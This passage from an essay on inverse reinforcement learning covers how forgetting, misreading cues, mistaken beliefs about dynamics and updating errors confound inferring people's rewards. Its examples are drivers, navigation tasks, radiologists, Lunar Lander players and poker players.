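This led the researchers to propose a model called Perceive, Retain, Choose, with five routes by which information can reach the decision to pull out. The simplest goes straight from what the driver sees to the decision. The second passes through a short-term store for visual and spatial information, which has limited capacity and which later head movements may overwrite. The third uses words, which visual scenes do not interfere with in the same way, so the researchers suggest teaching drivers to "See bike, say bike". In the fourth, a sense of threat acts directly on the decision, and the fifth involves the driver's goals.

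In IRL terms, the goals belong to the reward, and the direct, visual and verbal routes belong to the belief rule. The threat route is harder to place because sudden fear could change how likely a collision seems or how much the driver wants to avoid one. Either change would make the driver hold back.

### Three explanations for a failed report

A driver who looks at a motorcycle but cannot report it may never have perceived it. Robbins and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that what a driver does after looking cannot affect whether they perceived the motorcycle when they looked. If later head movements predict the failure to report it, something probably went wrong after the driver looked.

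That argument is reasonable but not decisive. With 11 drivers, finding no difference in looking time is weak evidence that there was none. The researchers suggest that drivers who missed the motorcycle may have looked around more because they expected a second vehicle. They doubt it, since drivers usually looked at the motorcycle, then at the car on the other side, then ahead. Distance is another problem. A motorcycle at 30 mph travels about 15 metres in the extra 1.2 seconds, so if the motorcycles were equally close when the driver pulled out, the unreported ones were further away and looked smaller when the driver last looked at them. The researchers found that reporting did not depend on the distance at which each driver was willing to pull out, but this does not establish how far away each motorcycle was when the driver looked at it.

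They favour the explanation that drivers took in the motorcycle and forgot it before deciding. But the drivers may have remembered it while deciding and forgotten it only when the screen went white. The same uncertainty arises whenever someone stops a drive to ask what the driver knows. The delay that predicted failure ended when the driver pulled out, which suggests that the memory was already weakening before the choice, but doesn't show that it had gone.

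The study also cannot show that forgetting caused anyone to pull out. All 11 drivers had pulled out in front of the motorcycle they did report, as we would expect when the vehicles were at a distance that each driver accepted half the time. If forgetting makes drivers pull out, they should remember fewer motorcycles on trials when they pull out than on trials when they wait. The researchers did not test memory when drivers waited, so we cannot compare the two.

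The three explanations imply different things for reward inference. If the driver never perceived the motorcycle, the gaze tracker wrongly added it to the observation record. If the driver perceived it but forgot it before acting, the record is correct and the memory part of the belief rule explains the choice. If the driver forgot it only during the test, they knew about the motorcycle and went anyway, so the choice reflects how they weigh delay against danger.

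### Pedestrians who appear while the driver looks away

Testing drivers while they are still driving avoids the problem of memories fading once the screen goes blank. Swan, Xu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*. Change blindness is the failure to notice an obvious change that happens during a brief interruption to vision. As a driver approached a junction in the simulator and looked at traffic on one side, a pedestrian appeared on the other. Drivers had to press a button when they noticed that a pedestrian had suddenly appeared. The researchers counted only trials in which the driver could see that spot both before and after the change.

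The 16 participants with normal vision missed 6.3% of these changes on average, although they fixated on the pedestrian every time. Individual rates ranged from 0 to 30%. They were looking out for the changes and had practised on a dozen of them, so unfamiliarity with the task does little to explain the misses.

The other 17 participants had lost the same part of the visual field in both eyes, usually after a stroke. They missed the pedestrian 16.7% of the time overall, 34.6% when it appeared on their blind side and 10.4% when it appeared on their seeing side. Swan and colleagues had predicted more misses in this group because its members have to rely on memory for whatever is on their blind side. Only three of the 17 currently drove, compared with 14 of the 16 participants with normal vision, so some of the difference between the groups may come from lack of practice. Lack of practice does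 not as easily explain the difference between each person's blind and seeing sides.

These results support a role for memory, but a different kind of memory from the one in the motorcycle study. The pedestrian was still there when the driver looked back. A driver could have seen the pedestrian and failed to press the button because they had forgotten that the place had been empty.

The retention formula treats each observation as a separate piece of evidence, so it leaves out evidence that comes from comparing two observations. A pedestrian who has walked up to the kerb since the driver last looked is more likely to cross than one who has stood there for a minute, but only a driver who remembers the earlier view can tell them apart. Forgetting an earlier observation can therefore also reduce what the driver learns from a new one.

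### Forgetting and the inferred cost ratio

The braking rule from the crossing example also applies at the junction. Let $L$ be the loss from pulling out during a conflict (a vehicle too close), and $c$ the loss from waiting needlessly. A driver pulls out when the believed odds of a conflict are below $c/L$, so an analyst who sees the driver pull out can infer that $L/c$ is less than one divided by those odds.

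Suppose the prior odds of a conflict are 1 to 99, and the driver glimpses a motorcycle, which multiplies the odds by 100. The driver then pulls out.

| Retention factor for the sighting | Believed probability of a conflict | What pulling out implies about $L/c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (remembered) | 50% | below 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | below 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | below 31 |
| 0 (forgotten) | 1% | below 99 |

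An analyst who assumes perfect memory must conclude that this driver minds an unnecessary wait more than pulling out in front of a motorcycle. But if the driver forgot the motorcycle, they could have made the same choice even if they mind pulling out in front of one 90 times as much as waiting unnecessarily.

The true figure could be higher still. A driver may forget the motorcycle but remember checking that side, and conclude that the road was probably clear because they don't remember seeing a vehicle. If this driver thinks that they forget a real vehicle one time in ten after checking, and that they never remember a vehicle that wasn't there, the believed odds fall to 1 in 990 and the limit on the cost ratio rises to 990. No retention factor between 0 and 1 can produce this result, because the forgotten sighting now counts as evidence against a conflict.

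Unlike a fixed prior, forgetting can vary from one occasion to the next, and this variation gives the analyst evidence. Suppose a driver with a cost ratio of 50 always does what seems best but forgets one sighting in ten. After ten identical sightings, the driver waits nine times and pulls out once. If the analyst assumes perfect memory, no single cost ratio makes both choices strictly best. The data look like those of the doctors whose blood pressure readings were missing from the spreadsheet, except that here the record is complete and the missing variable is whether the driver remembered the sighting.

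An analyst who attributes the inconsistency to softmax noise will still get an estimate of the cost ratio, but it will depend on the temperature they assume. The best-fitting ratio is about 5.4 if the temperature equals $c$ and about 45 if it is ten times higher. The true ratio of 50 does not affect either estimate, because any driver who waits when they remember and goes when they forget would make the same choices.

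Varying the delay between looking and choosing is more informative. In the crossing example, the driver brakes for fresh cues once their likelihood ratio reaches 10. If the driver needs a ratio of 100 after looking away for two seconds, a retention factor of a half would explain it. But time changes rewards as well. Robbins and colleagues note that a driver who has waited a while at a busy junction may accept a gap they rejected earlier. A tenfold rise in the penalty for further delay would also move the threshold from 10 to 100.

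Forgetting and impatience have opposite effects on braking at a place where the driver expects people to cross and brakes unless the cues indicate otherwise. Suppose that when the cues are fresh, this driver carries on only if their likelihood ratio is below 1 to 10. If the driver forgot half the evidence, the ratio would have to be below 1 to 100, so the driver would brake more often. If the driver instead became ten times as impatient, any ratio below 1 to 1 would be enough, so the driver would brake less often. If the driver had the same cost ratio in both places, an analyst could find the retention factor by comparing the driver's braking in each, but still could not separate the prior from the cost ratio.

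### Leaky memory or an expectation of slow movement

The firefly task, a navigation game, avoids one of these difficulties because the experimenter sets the goal. Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*. A target flashes briefly on a virtual plain and disappears, and the player uses a joystick to steer to where it was and stop there. Small triangles cover the ground, but each jumps elsewhere after about a quarter of a second, so none can serve as a landmark. Players can judge their speed only from optic flow, the streaming of the scene past them, and have to keep a running total of their movement to know where they are.

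A player could ignore the screen and work out their position from how they had moved the joystick. Alefantis and colleagues tested whether players did this by pushing them off course at random, changing how fast a given joystick movement carried them, and thinning out or removing the triangles. Their results indicate that both people and monkeys relied heavily on what they saw.

Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias*, found that people in this kind of task tend to travel too far. One possible reason is leaky memory. If players gradually lose part of their running total of distance as they move, they think they have covered less ground than they have and keep going. The other possible reason is a prior that favours slow speeds. Players who expect to be moving slowly will underestimate their speed at each moment, and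 so underestimate the distance they have covered even if their memory is perfect.

Simple versions of the two explanations show how they can be told apart. *Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion*, a study of how people judge how far they have moved, gives a formula for the leaky total. That study's model puts the remembered distance after travelling $d$ metres at

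$$\frac{g}{\alpha}\left(1-e^{-\alpha d}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gain, or how much each metre adds to the total, and $\alpha$ is the leak. With a gain of 1 and a leak of 0.1 per metre, a player aiming for a target 2 metres away stops at 2.2 metres, and one aiming for 5 metres stops at 6.9. The error grows faster than the distance. A player who underestimates every speed by a fifth stops at 2.5 and 6.25 metres, which is 25% too far both times.

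The quality of the optic flow gives a further test. A Bayesian player relies more on the prior when the evidence is poor. If the prior and the noise in the speed signal both follow bell curves, with the prior centred on zero, the estimated speed is the measured speed multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. When the noise has a quarter of the prior's variance, this factor is 0.8. When the two are equal, it falls to 0.5. Less reliable flow should therefore lead to more overshooting. A leak that acts only on the stored total gives no reason to expect this.

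Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues varied the reliability and range of the optic flow and compared how well models of each kind fitted the players' paths. The slow-speed prior explained the overshooting better. They also found that players stopped short over long distances instead of overshooting. *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, which reports later experiments on this kind of navigation, attributes the reversal to uncertainty that builds up over about ten seconds of travel. As players move, they become less certain of their position. The chance of being inside the target can therefore be highest slightly before their best guess reaches its centre, so a player trying to collect the reward should stop there. A leak in the player's estimate of distance travelled would instead produce a growing overshoot.

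These results count against only one kind of memory leak. If the player keeps track of the distance still to go, and the memory of that distance leaks, they will stop too soon. With the same leak of 0.1 per metre, a player heading for a target at 5 metres would stop at about 4.1. The study of perceived travel distance uses this kind of leak for tasks in which people move to a target they have seen. So a stopping point can't show whether memory leaks without an account of what the player is remembering.

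*Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* supports the view that leakage is a minor problem. Participants followed winding paths in virtual reality, with cues from their own bodies as well as from vision, and estimated their position at several stops. This let the researchers separate leak, gain, constant bias and random noise, and account for mistakes in reporting a correctly tracked position. Most of the error came from noise in the participants' sense of speed, which accumulated as they moved.

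An IRL analyst who had the exact optic flow and assumed perfect tracking would conclude that a player who keeps stopping at 6.9 metres wants to be there. The experimenter knows that the firefly was at 5 metres. If the analyst allowed for a leak, the inferred goal would move back to 5 metres on those trials, even if a slow-speed prior had really caused the overshoot. But the inferred goal would be wrong again when the triangles became sparser, because the player would overshoot further and the leak would not account for the difference.

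## Expertise in reading cues and predicting consequences

An observation record doesn't contain the demonstrator's knowledge of what a cue indicates about the present or what an action will lead to. Both belong to the demonstrator's model of the world, and a driver who remembers every glance perfectly can still get either wrong. One learner driver may see a pedestrian's foot come off the kerb without knowing how often that comes before a crossing. Another may be sure that the pedestrian is about to cross but misjudge how far the car will travel before it stops.

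A POMDP has separate parts for reading cues, the observation probabilities $O$, and for predicting consequences, the transition probabilities $T$. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) builds a simulated driver with both parts. The driver updates its beliefs about things it can't see, such as a pedestrian behind an obstacle, and plans by simulating the next four seconds under different sequences of actions. A separate program generates events in the street, so the driver's model can be wrong about either cues or consequences.

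Reading cues and predicting consequences overlap a little. A driver who has looked away for two seconds needs $T$ to estimate where the pedestrian is now, so a mistake about how people move also makes that estimate wrong.

Expertise also affects where people look, but this difference can appear in the record. A gaze tracker can show that an experienced driver checks the gap between two parked vans while a learner watches the car ahead. People who read a cue well probably also look for it more. Engström and colleagues score each plan partly by how much the driver expects to learn from it, which gives the driver a reason to check the mirror before overtaking. The score is lower if the driver expects the observation to be unreliable. By the same reasoning, a driver who doesn't know that a turned head is informative has little reason to look at heads.

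A comparison of learners with experienced drivers therefore has to separate how they interpret hazards from how they look at them. The number of hazards each group responds to depends on both, so researchers would need to compare occasions on which both groups fixated the same hazard for about the same time. Even then, a learner who is slow to press a button to report a hazard may have read the cue as weak or may want stronger evidence before calling anything a hazard. In signal detection theory, wanting stronger evidence is called having a stricter criterion. Asking both groups how likely the pedestrian is to cross would be more informative than the button press.

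### What a cue indicates

Suppose that a learner and an experienced driver watch the same pedestrian, and both start from a 1% prior. We can describe how strongly each of them reads the cues by an evidence weight $w$, which is the power to which the driver in effect raises the correct likelihood ratio $\Lambda$:

$$\text{believed odds} = \text{prior odds}\times\Lambda^{w}.$$

A driver with a weight of 1 updates correctly. With a weight of 2, the driver treats a cue with a likelihood ratio of 10 as if the ratio were 100, and with a weight of 0.5, as if it were about 3. As before, the driver in the table starts braking when the true ratio reaches 10. The last column shows when a car with accurate beliefs would brake if it used the inferred cost ratio.

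| Evidence weight | Driver's belief at the point of braking | Cost ratio $L/c$ | Likelihood ratio at which the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31.3 | 3.2 |

The driver's behaviour, prior and observation record are the same in every row, but the highest cost ratio is more than 30 times the lowest. An analyst who assumes that a learner with a weight of 0.5 reads cues correctly will underestimate how much the learner cares about pedestrians.

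A weight below 1 can be reasonable. Learners who know they often confuse a pedestrian checking for traffic with one glancing at a friend should discount what they think they saw. But the same weight could also come from a reasoning error, if someone knows how strong the evidence is but updates too little on it.

For a single look, the evidence weight has the same effect as the retention factor for memory, but forgetting takes time. If a driver needs a likelihood ratio of 10 while still looking at the pedestrian, the explanation can be misreading but not forgetting.

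Expertise probably varies from cue to cue, which gives the analyst some evidence about it. Suppose a driver brakes for a turned head once its likelihood ratio reaches 10, but for a quickening walk only at 100. A driver with a single prior and cost ratio who read both cues correctly would have the same threshold for each. The analyst can infer that this driver gives turned heads twice the weight of quickening walks, because $10^2=100$.

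The overall level of the weights remains unknown. Weights of 2 and 1 fit this driver if the cost ratio is 0.99, weights of 1 and 0.5 if it is 9.9, and weights of 0.5 and 0.25 if it is 31.3.

### Skill and caution among radiologists

Misreading can also be erratic, so that the same cue seems strong one day and weak the next. This produces extra mistakes, and an analyst who can observe them may be able to separate skill from the penalties for error.

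Radiologists face a decision much like the driver's when they judge from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. Missing a case is usually worse than treating somebody who doesn't have it. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* (2021) compared certified radiologists, radiology residents and residents from other specialties. Both groups of residents suspected pneumonia on the right side of the chest more often than the certified radiologists did. The residents from other specialties also reported fewer cases of fluid around the lungs than the other two groups. We can't tell from the number of findings whether these residents read the images less well or worried more about missing pneumonia and less about missing fluid.

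Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used data on what happened to patients after their X-rays. In their data, 3,199 radiologists read 4,663,840 X-rays ordered in emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so after adjustment for time and place, each radiologist should see roughly the same mix of patients.

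The researchers measured two rates for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share who were not diagnosed at first but were within the next ten days. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, because an extra diagnosis prevents a miss when the patient has pneumonia and never causes one.

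Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. The relationship was even stronger in the 44 of 104 hospital stations where patients' ages were well balanced across radiologists. Differences in caution can't produce this pattern, so Chan and colleagues conclude that the radiologists who diagnosed more patients read the images less accurately.

Less accurate radiologists have a good reason to diagnose more. If a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, somebody who is unsure should err on the side of treatment. Chan and colleagues build a model of this. Each patient has a hidden severity, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and has pneumonia if it exceeds a cutoff $\bar v$. The radiologist perceives a noisy version of the severity. Skill, $\alpha$, is the correlation between the two. If a miss is $\beta$ times as costly as a false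 alarm, the radiologist should diagnose pneumonia when the perceived severity exceeds

$$k=\frac{\bar v-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\right)}{\alpha},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The term with the square root measures how uncertain the radiologist remains after looking at the image. When $\beta$ is greater than 1, more uncertainty makes the radiologist quicker to diagnose, as long as the image still carries a reasonable amount of information.

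Average skill came out at 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. The average cost ratio was 6.71, and it ran from 5.60 to 7.91 between the same percentiles. We can see what skill does by putting two radiologists into the model with the same cost ratio and the estimated 5.1% rate of pneumonia. (The percentages leave out the third of X-rays that the model treats as obviously free of pneumonia.)

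| | Less skilled radiologist | More skilled radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| True cost ratio | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| Patients diagnosed | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Patients missed | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Cost ratio inferred from the diagnosis rate, assuming a skill of 0.85 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

An analyst who saw only the diagnosis rates and assumed the two radiologists were equally skilled would conclude that the first minds missing a case much more than the second. That assumption alone produces the gap between 5.2 and 7.5, which is about as wide as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimated cost ratios.

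If all the radiologists had the same skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by an estimated 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. If they all had the same cost ratio, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by an estimated 29%, with no significant effect on the variation in miss rates. Chan and colleagues note that earlier studies of doctors had assumed either equal skill or equal preferences. Their results suggest that neither assumption holds for these radiologists.

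The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so the data contain misses but no confirmed false alarms. The researchers had to estimate how common pneumonia was, and without assuming bell curves they could only place it between 1.5% and 7.3%. The finding that radiologists differ in skill holds across this whole range.

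The model also assumes that radiologists know their own skill. If a radiologist has a skill of 0.85 and a cost ratio of 6.71 but believes their skill is only 0.76, they will use the same threshold as the less skilled radiologist in the table, and the method will return a cost ratio of 7.5. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs about skill would look the same as different preferences, and they show an alternative version in which every radiologist has a cost ratio of 6.71 and only perceived skill varies. This doesn't matter much for their purposes, because a badly chosen threshold harms patients equally whatever the reason for it, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the radiologist values.

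A radiologist who overrates the evidence in every image by the same power still ranks the images correctly. This uniform error in the evidence weight only moves the threshold, which a different cost ratio could also do, so the method cannot detect it. The method can detect erratic reading, because that puts the images in the wrong order.

"Skill" here also covers more than the ability to interpret what one has seen. The more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports, and they may have examined parts of the image that others skipped. If so, eye tracking would show a difference between their observation records. Chan and colleagues also note that their measure of skill includes help from colleagues and how well the radiologist communicates with other doctors.

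### What an action leads to

A demonstrator who sees everything and reads it correctly may still be wrong about what happens next. Suppose a player in a platform game comes to a gap, with the whole screen visible and nothing on it ambiguous. Jumping across wins 10 points, and falling loses $F$ points. A safe bridge is worth 7 points after accounting for the detour. The player takes the bridge.

If the player believes that the jump succeeds with probability $p$, the bridge is better when $10p-(1-p)F<7$, or

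$$F>\frac{10p-7}{1-p}.$$

| Believed chance that the jump succeeds | What taking the bridge implies about $F$ |
|---|---|
| 60% | no penalty needed |
| 80% | above 5 |
| 90% | above 20 |
| 99% | above 290 |

A player who takes the bridge despite being 90% confident of making the jump must mind falling more than twice as much as they want the 10 points. A player who is 60% confident would take the bridge even if they didn't mind falling, because the jump would be worth only 6 points on average.

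These rewards lead to different behaviour when another agent uses them. For a program that can make the jump 85% of the time, jumping is worth 8.5 points if $F$ is 0, so the program jumps. If $F$ is 21, jumping is worth about 5.4 points, so the program takes the bridge.

The analyst could look up how often this player has landed similar jumps, but that gives the real probability of success, which may differ from what the player believes. A player who has fallen four times in ten may blame a sticky button and still feel 90% confident, while one who has never fallen may feel that a fall is due.

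Assumptions about the reward can rule out some beliefs. If a player with a belief of 60% jumps, falling would have to be worth at least 2.5 points to them. An analyst who is sure that nobody likes falling can reject that belief, unless the player enjoys jumping itself.

### A reward for every believed future

The platform game has a single choice, but the same problem arises for a demonstrator who plans over many steps. Whatever the demonstrator believes about the consequences of actions, some reward would explain their behaviour.

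Let the current state be fully visible, and let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the demonstrator chooses action $a$ in state $s$. Write $\tilde T(s,a,s')$ for the transition probabilities that the demonstrator believes in, which may be wrong. A demonstrator who plans ahead with softmax choice satisfies

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s,a)&=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s,a,s')\,V(s'),\\ V(s)&=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},\\ \pi(a\mid s)&=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}. \end{aligned}$$

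The first line is the Bellman equation, which sets an action's value to its immediate reward plus the discounted value the demonstrator expects from the next state. $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, and $\tau$ is the temperature.

Normally the reward comes first and the equations deliver the policy. To go the other way, take the observed policy, choose any $\tilde T$ at all, and choose any number $V(s)$ for each state. Set

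$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\tau\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

and solve the Bellman equation for the reward:

$$R(s,a)=V(s)+\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

We can check this by substituting $Q$ into the other two lines. The choice probabilities sum to 1, so the second line gives the $V(s)$ we started with, and the third gives the observed $\pi(a\mid s)$. The reward therefore reproduces the policy exactly for any $\tilde T$. For a demonstrator who never makes mistakes, the same method works if we give the chosen action in each state a $Q$ equal to $V(s)$ and every other action a lower $Q$.

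If we set every $V(s)$ to zero, $\tilde T$ drops out and the reward is $\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Rawat and Rust call a version of this the trivial estimator. This reward is higher for actions people take more often, so it fits any behaviour under any beliefs but doesn't explain it.

The free choice of $V$ is the familiar potential shaping, which exists even when beliefs are known. An analyst can remove it by fixing the reward of one action, $a_0$, at zero in every state. Then $V$ has to satisfy

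$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s,a_0,s')\,V(s')-\tau\log\pi(a_0\mid s),$$

which has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. Each believed $\tilde T$ now goes with exactly one reward. But the analyst still doesn't know which $\tilde T$ is right, and changing it usually changes the reward.

Rawat and Rust give a general formula for the number of unknowns in such a problem. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are

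$$1+|S|(|A|-1)+|S|^2|A|$$

unknowns, while the policy supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers. For 10 states and 3 actions, that is 321 unknowns against 20 observed quantities. The discount factor accounts for one of the unknowns and the rewards for 20, with one action's reward already fixed in each state. The other 300 are beliefs about what actions lead to. (The probabilities for each state and action have to sum to 1, so strictly only 270 of these are free, and the total is 291.)

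If the analyst knew the discount factor and the beliefs, they would have 20 unknown rewards and 20 observed numbers. The shortage of data comes almost entirely from the beliefs, and it worsens in larger problems because the number of beliefs grows with the square of the number of states. A problem with 100 states and 3 actions has 30,000 transition probabilities but only 200 observed numbers.

Nobody holds 30,000 unrelated beliefs about a game. A player who thinks gravity is weak will expect it to be weak everywhere on the screen. The analyst has a much better chance of finding a player's beliefs if a few parameters can describe them.

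### Lunar Lander

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried this in an early experiment with a spacecraft game. They gave people tasks with known rewards and looked for a model of the game's physics under which the players' actions would have been close to optimal. Their method uses the same softmax equations as the derivation above, but with $R$ known and $\tilde T$ unknown. They also assumed they knew the real physics and that each player's beliefs stayed the same. In principle the method can run without known rewards, but they found that this usually made it too difficult to learn the right beliefs.

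Even if the reward is known, observing a single task isn't enough to identify the player's beliefs. If a player is always trying to reach the same spot, assuming the player believes every action leads straight there can explain anything the player does. Reddy and colleagues therefore had people pursue several goals and required one set of beliefs to explain their actions in all of them. They also tested a restriction that allowed players to expect only outcomes that some action could really produce.

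The first experiments used simulated users, whose beliefs the researchers could set. One user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing left might move it down. Estimates of this user's beliefs grew more accurate as the number of goals increased. Restricting the possible outcomes helped when the controls were scrambled the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from place to place. Another simulated user steered as though objects had no inertia, and the method correctly recovered this mistaken belief.

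Reddy and colleagues also tested reward inference on the grid. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, learned the wrong rewards. When they first estimated the user's beliefs on known tasks and then gave those beliefs to the IRL algorithm, it learned accurate rewards. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

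Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags had nine possible positions, giving nine tasks with known rewards, and each player attempted each task five times without assistance. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate the strength of gravity. The method searched over seven settings of the game's physics, such as engine power. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the players' actions made most sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did.

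Reddy and colleagues used this estimate to help people play. For each command, a program inferred the result the player expected and fired whichever thruster would come closest to producing it in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. They rated their agreement that their intended actions were carried out at 2.75 out of 7 without help and 5.25 with it.

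The improvement is only indirect evidence about what the players believed. The assisted spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, which might have helped any player, and nobody measured the players' beliefs in another way. A player who knew the true speed but reacted late could have crashed in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. Letting players pause before each command would help separate these explanations, since a pause gives a slow player time to catch up but doesn't correct a mistaken belief.

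The experiment with people also did not involve inferring what they wanted, because the game set the goal. The method had to infer rewards only for the simulated users. The 2025 study of tennis servers likewise treated the reward as known.

To infer a person's unknown rewards with the two-stage method, an analyst must assume that the person holds the same beliefs in the new task as in the known ones. This is plausible for someone who has long practised with a machine and still finds it awkward. It is less plausible for a beginner, who may learn how fast the spacecraft falls while the analyst is still recording their crashes.

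## Inference from information that was seen

A poker player can see an opponent raise, remember the raise and know how often that opponent raises with a good hand, yet still misjudge the chance of winning. The inference rule is the part of the belief rule by which a demonstrator draws a conclusion from evidence they have seen, remembered and understood. An analyst with a perfect record of the game still has to guess this rule.

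The player could go wrong in several ways. In an updating error, they know how strong the evidence is but adjust their belief too little or too much. In a strategic error, they misjudge how other people choose, for instance by treating a raise as though the opponent had made it without looking at their cards. In limited planning, they stop too early when working out what an action leads to, so they may have an accurate belief $f(h)$ about the cards but miscalculate the value $Q$. The analyst's problem is the same in each case, because a choice that looks foolish under one reward can look sensible under another.

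### A poker call

Suppose a player who calls gains 100 chips by winning and loses 50 otherwise, while a player who folds loses nothing more. Before the opponent raised, the player had an even chance of winning. The player knows that the opponent raises three times as often with the better hand as with the worse one.

A player who updates correctly lowers their estimated odds of winning from 1:1 to 1:3, a 25% chance. Calling is then worth $0.25\times100-0.75\times50=-12.5$ chips on average. If the player calls anyway, an analyst who assumes correct updating must conclude that staying in the hand gives the player enjoyment worth at least 12.5 chips.

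With an evidence weight of 0.5, which here reflects an updating error rather than a misread cue, the odds fall only to 1 to $\sqrt3$, or a chance of about 37%, and the call gains about 5 chips.

A strategic error can produce almost the same belief. Suppose the opponent raises on 60% of better hands and 20% of worse ones, or 40% overall. A player who thinks there is an even chance that the opponent is ignoring their own cards will expect raises on 50% of better hands and 30% of worse ones. To that player, a raise seems only 1.67 times as likely with a better hand as with a worse one, when it is actually 3 times as likely.

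| How the player treats the raise | Believed chance of winning | Average result of calling | Enjoyment needed to explain the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 25% | −12.5 | at least 12.5 |
| Evidence weight of 0.5 | 36.6% | +4.9 | none |
| Thinks the opponent may be ignoring their cards | 37.5% | +6.25 | none |
| Ignores the raise | 50% | +25 | none |

Suppose a program with accurate odds plays on this person's behalf. It should call when the chance of winning exceeds 25% if it allows for 12.5 chips of enjoyment, and 33% if it doesn't. A player who was only under-reacting would want it to use the 33% threshold.

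Raising the stakes is one way to tell the explanations apart. If every amount is ten times larger, a player who updates correctly expects to lose 125 chips by calling. Enjoyment worth 12.5 chips no longer outweighs that loss, so this player folds. The under-reacting player still expects a gain and calls. This test assumes that enjoyment does not grow with the stakes, which is doubtful for people who find a big pot exciting.

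An experimenter could separate the updating error from the strategic one by replacing the opponent with a machine that raises at published rates. A player who believes the machine follows those rates, but still acts as though the chance of winning were 37%, is updating too little.

Showing the effect of limited planning requires a hand with another round of betting. Suppose the player correctly believes they have a 40% chance of winning, so the call looks worth $+10$ chips. But this opponent always bets another 100 on the next card, regardless of what cards the opponent holds. If the player matches that bet, they will either win 200 or lose 150, for an average loss of 10. If they fold at that point, they lose 50. They should therefore fold now. A player who considers only the current bet will call, and an analyst who assumes the player looked further ahead will infer enjoyment worth at least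 10 chips.

### Payoffs hidden in boxes

Standard choice data do not separate what people value from what they perceive, as Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. Some economists have therefore hidden a game's payoffs in boxes on a computer screen and logged every box that a player opens. The log is a nearly complete observation record for those payoffs.

*Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention* (Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues, 2014) used this method with a betting game. A computer picks one of three states, A, B or C, with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each player then chooses between a sure payoff and a bet. If both bet, each receives an amount that depends on the state. Otherwise both receive the sure payoff.

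Let the sure payoff be 10, and suppose player 1 knows that the state is A or B. A bet would give player 1 a payoff of 25 in A and 5 in B, which averages 15, more than the sure payoff. But player 2 would get nothing from a bet in A and can recognise A, so player 2 will refuse to bet there. The bet can take effect only in B, where player 1 gets 5 instead of 10. Player 1 should therefore take the sure payoff, and needs to open player 2's box for state A to find this out.

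Brocas and colleagues call this a simple situation. In a complex one, a player has to predict how someone in player 1's position will reason. Player 2 knows that the state is B or C and has to work out whether player 1 will bet, which depends on what player 1 expects player 2 to do in A. So player 2 has to look up their own payoff in A, even though they know that A has not occurred.

The researchers compared choices with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. The main experiment had 58 participants at Caltech and UCLA. Each played 40 rounds against randomly changing opponents, and after each round learned the state, the other player's choice and their own payoff. When participants knew the state exactly, they made the equilibrium choice at least 96% of the time. The table shows the results when they did not know it exactly, leaving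 out cases where simply averaging one's own payoffs also leads to the equilibrium choice.

| | Simple, Caltech | Simple, UCLA | Complex, Caltech | Complex, UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every necessary box and chose the equilibrium action | 61% | 43% | 21% | 16% |
| Opened every necessary box and chose the other action | 25% | 39% | 42% | 37% |
| Left a necessary box unopened | 14% | 18% | 37% | 47% |

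Even in complex situations, participants opened every necessary box more than half the time, but they still departed from equilibrium on about two thirds of those occasions. The log counts a click of about 50 milliseconds as a look, so some of these participants may not have taken in the number. That probably doesn't explain much, because participants who opened the necessary boxes divided their time among the boxes similarly whether or not they then chose the equilibrium action. Another 40 people played with all the payoffs visible and made similar choices, so the effort of opening boxes and remembering their contents can't account for most of the departures.

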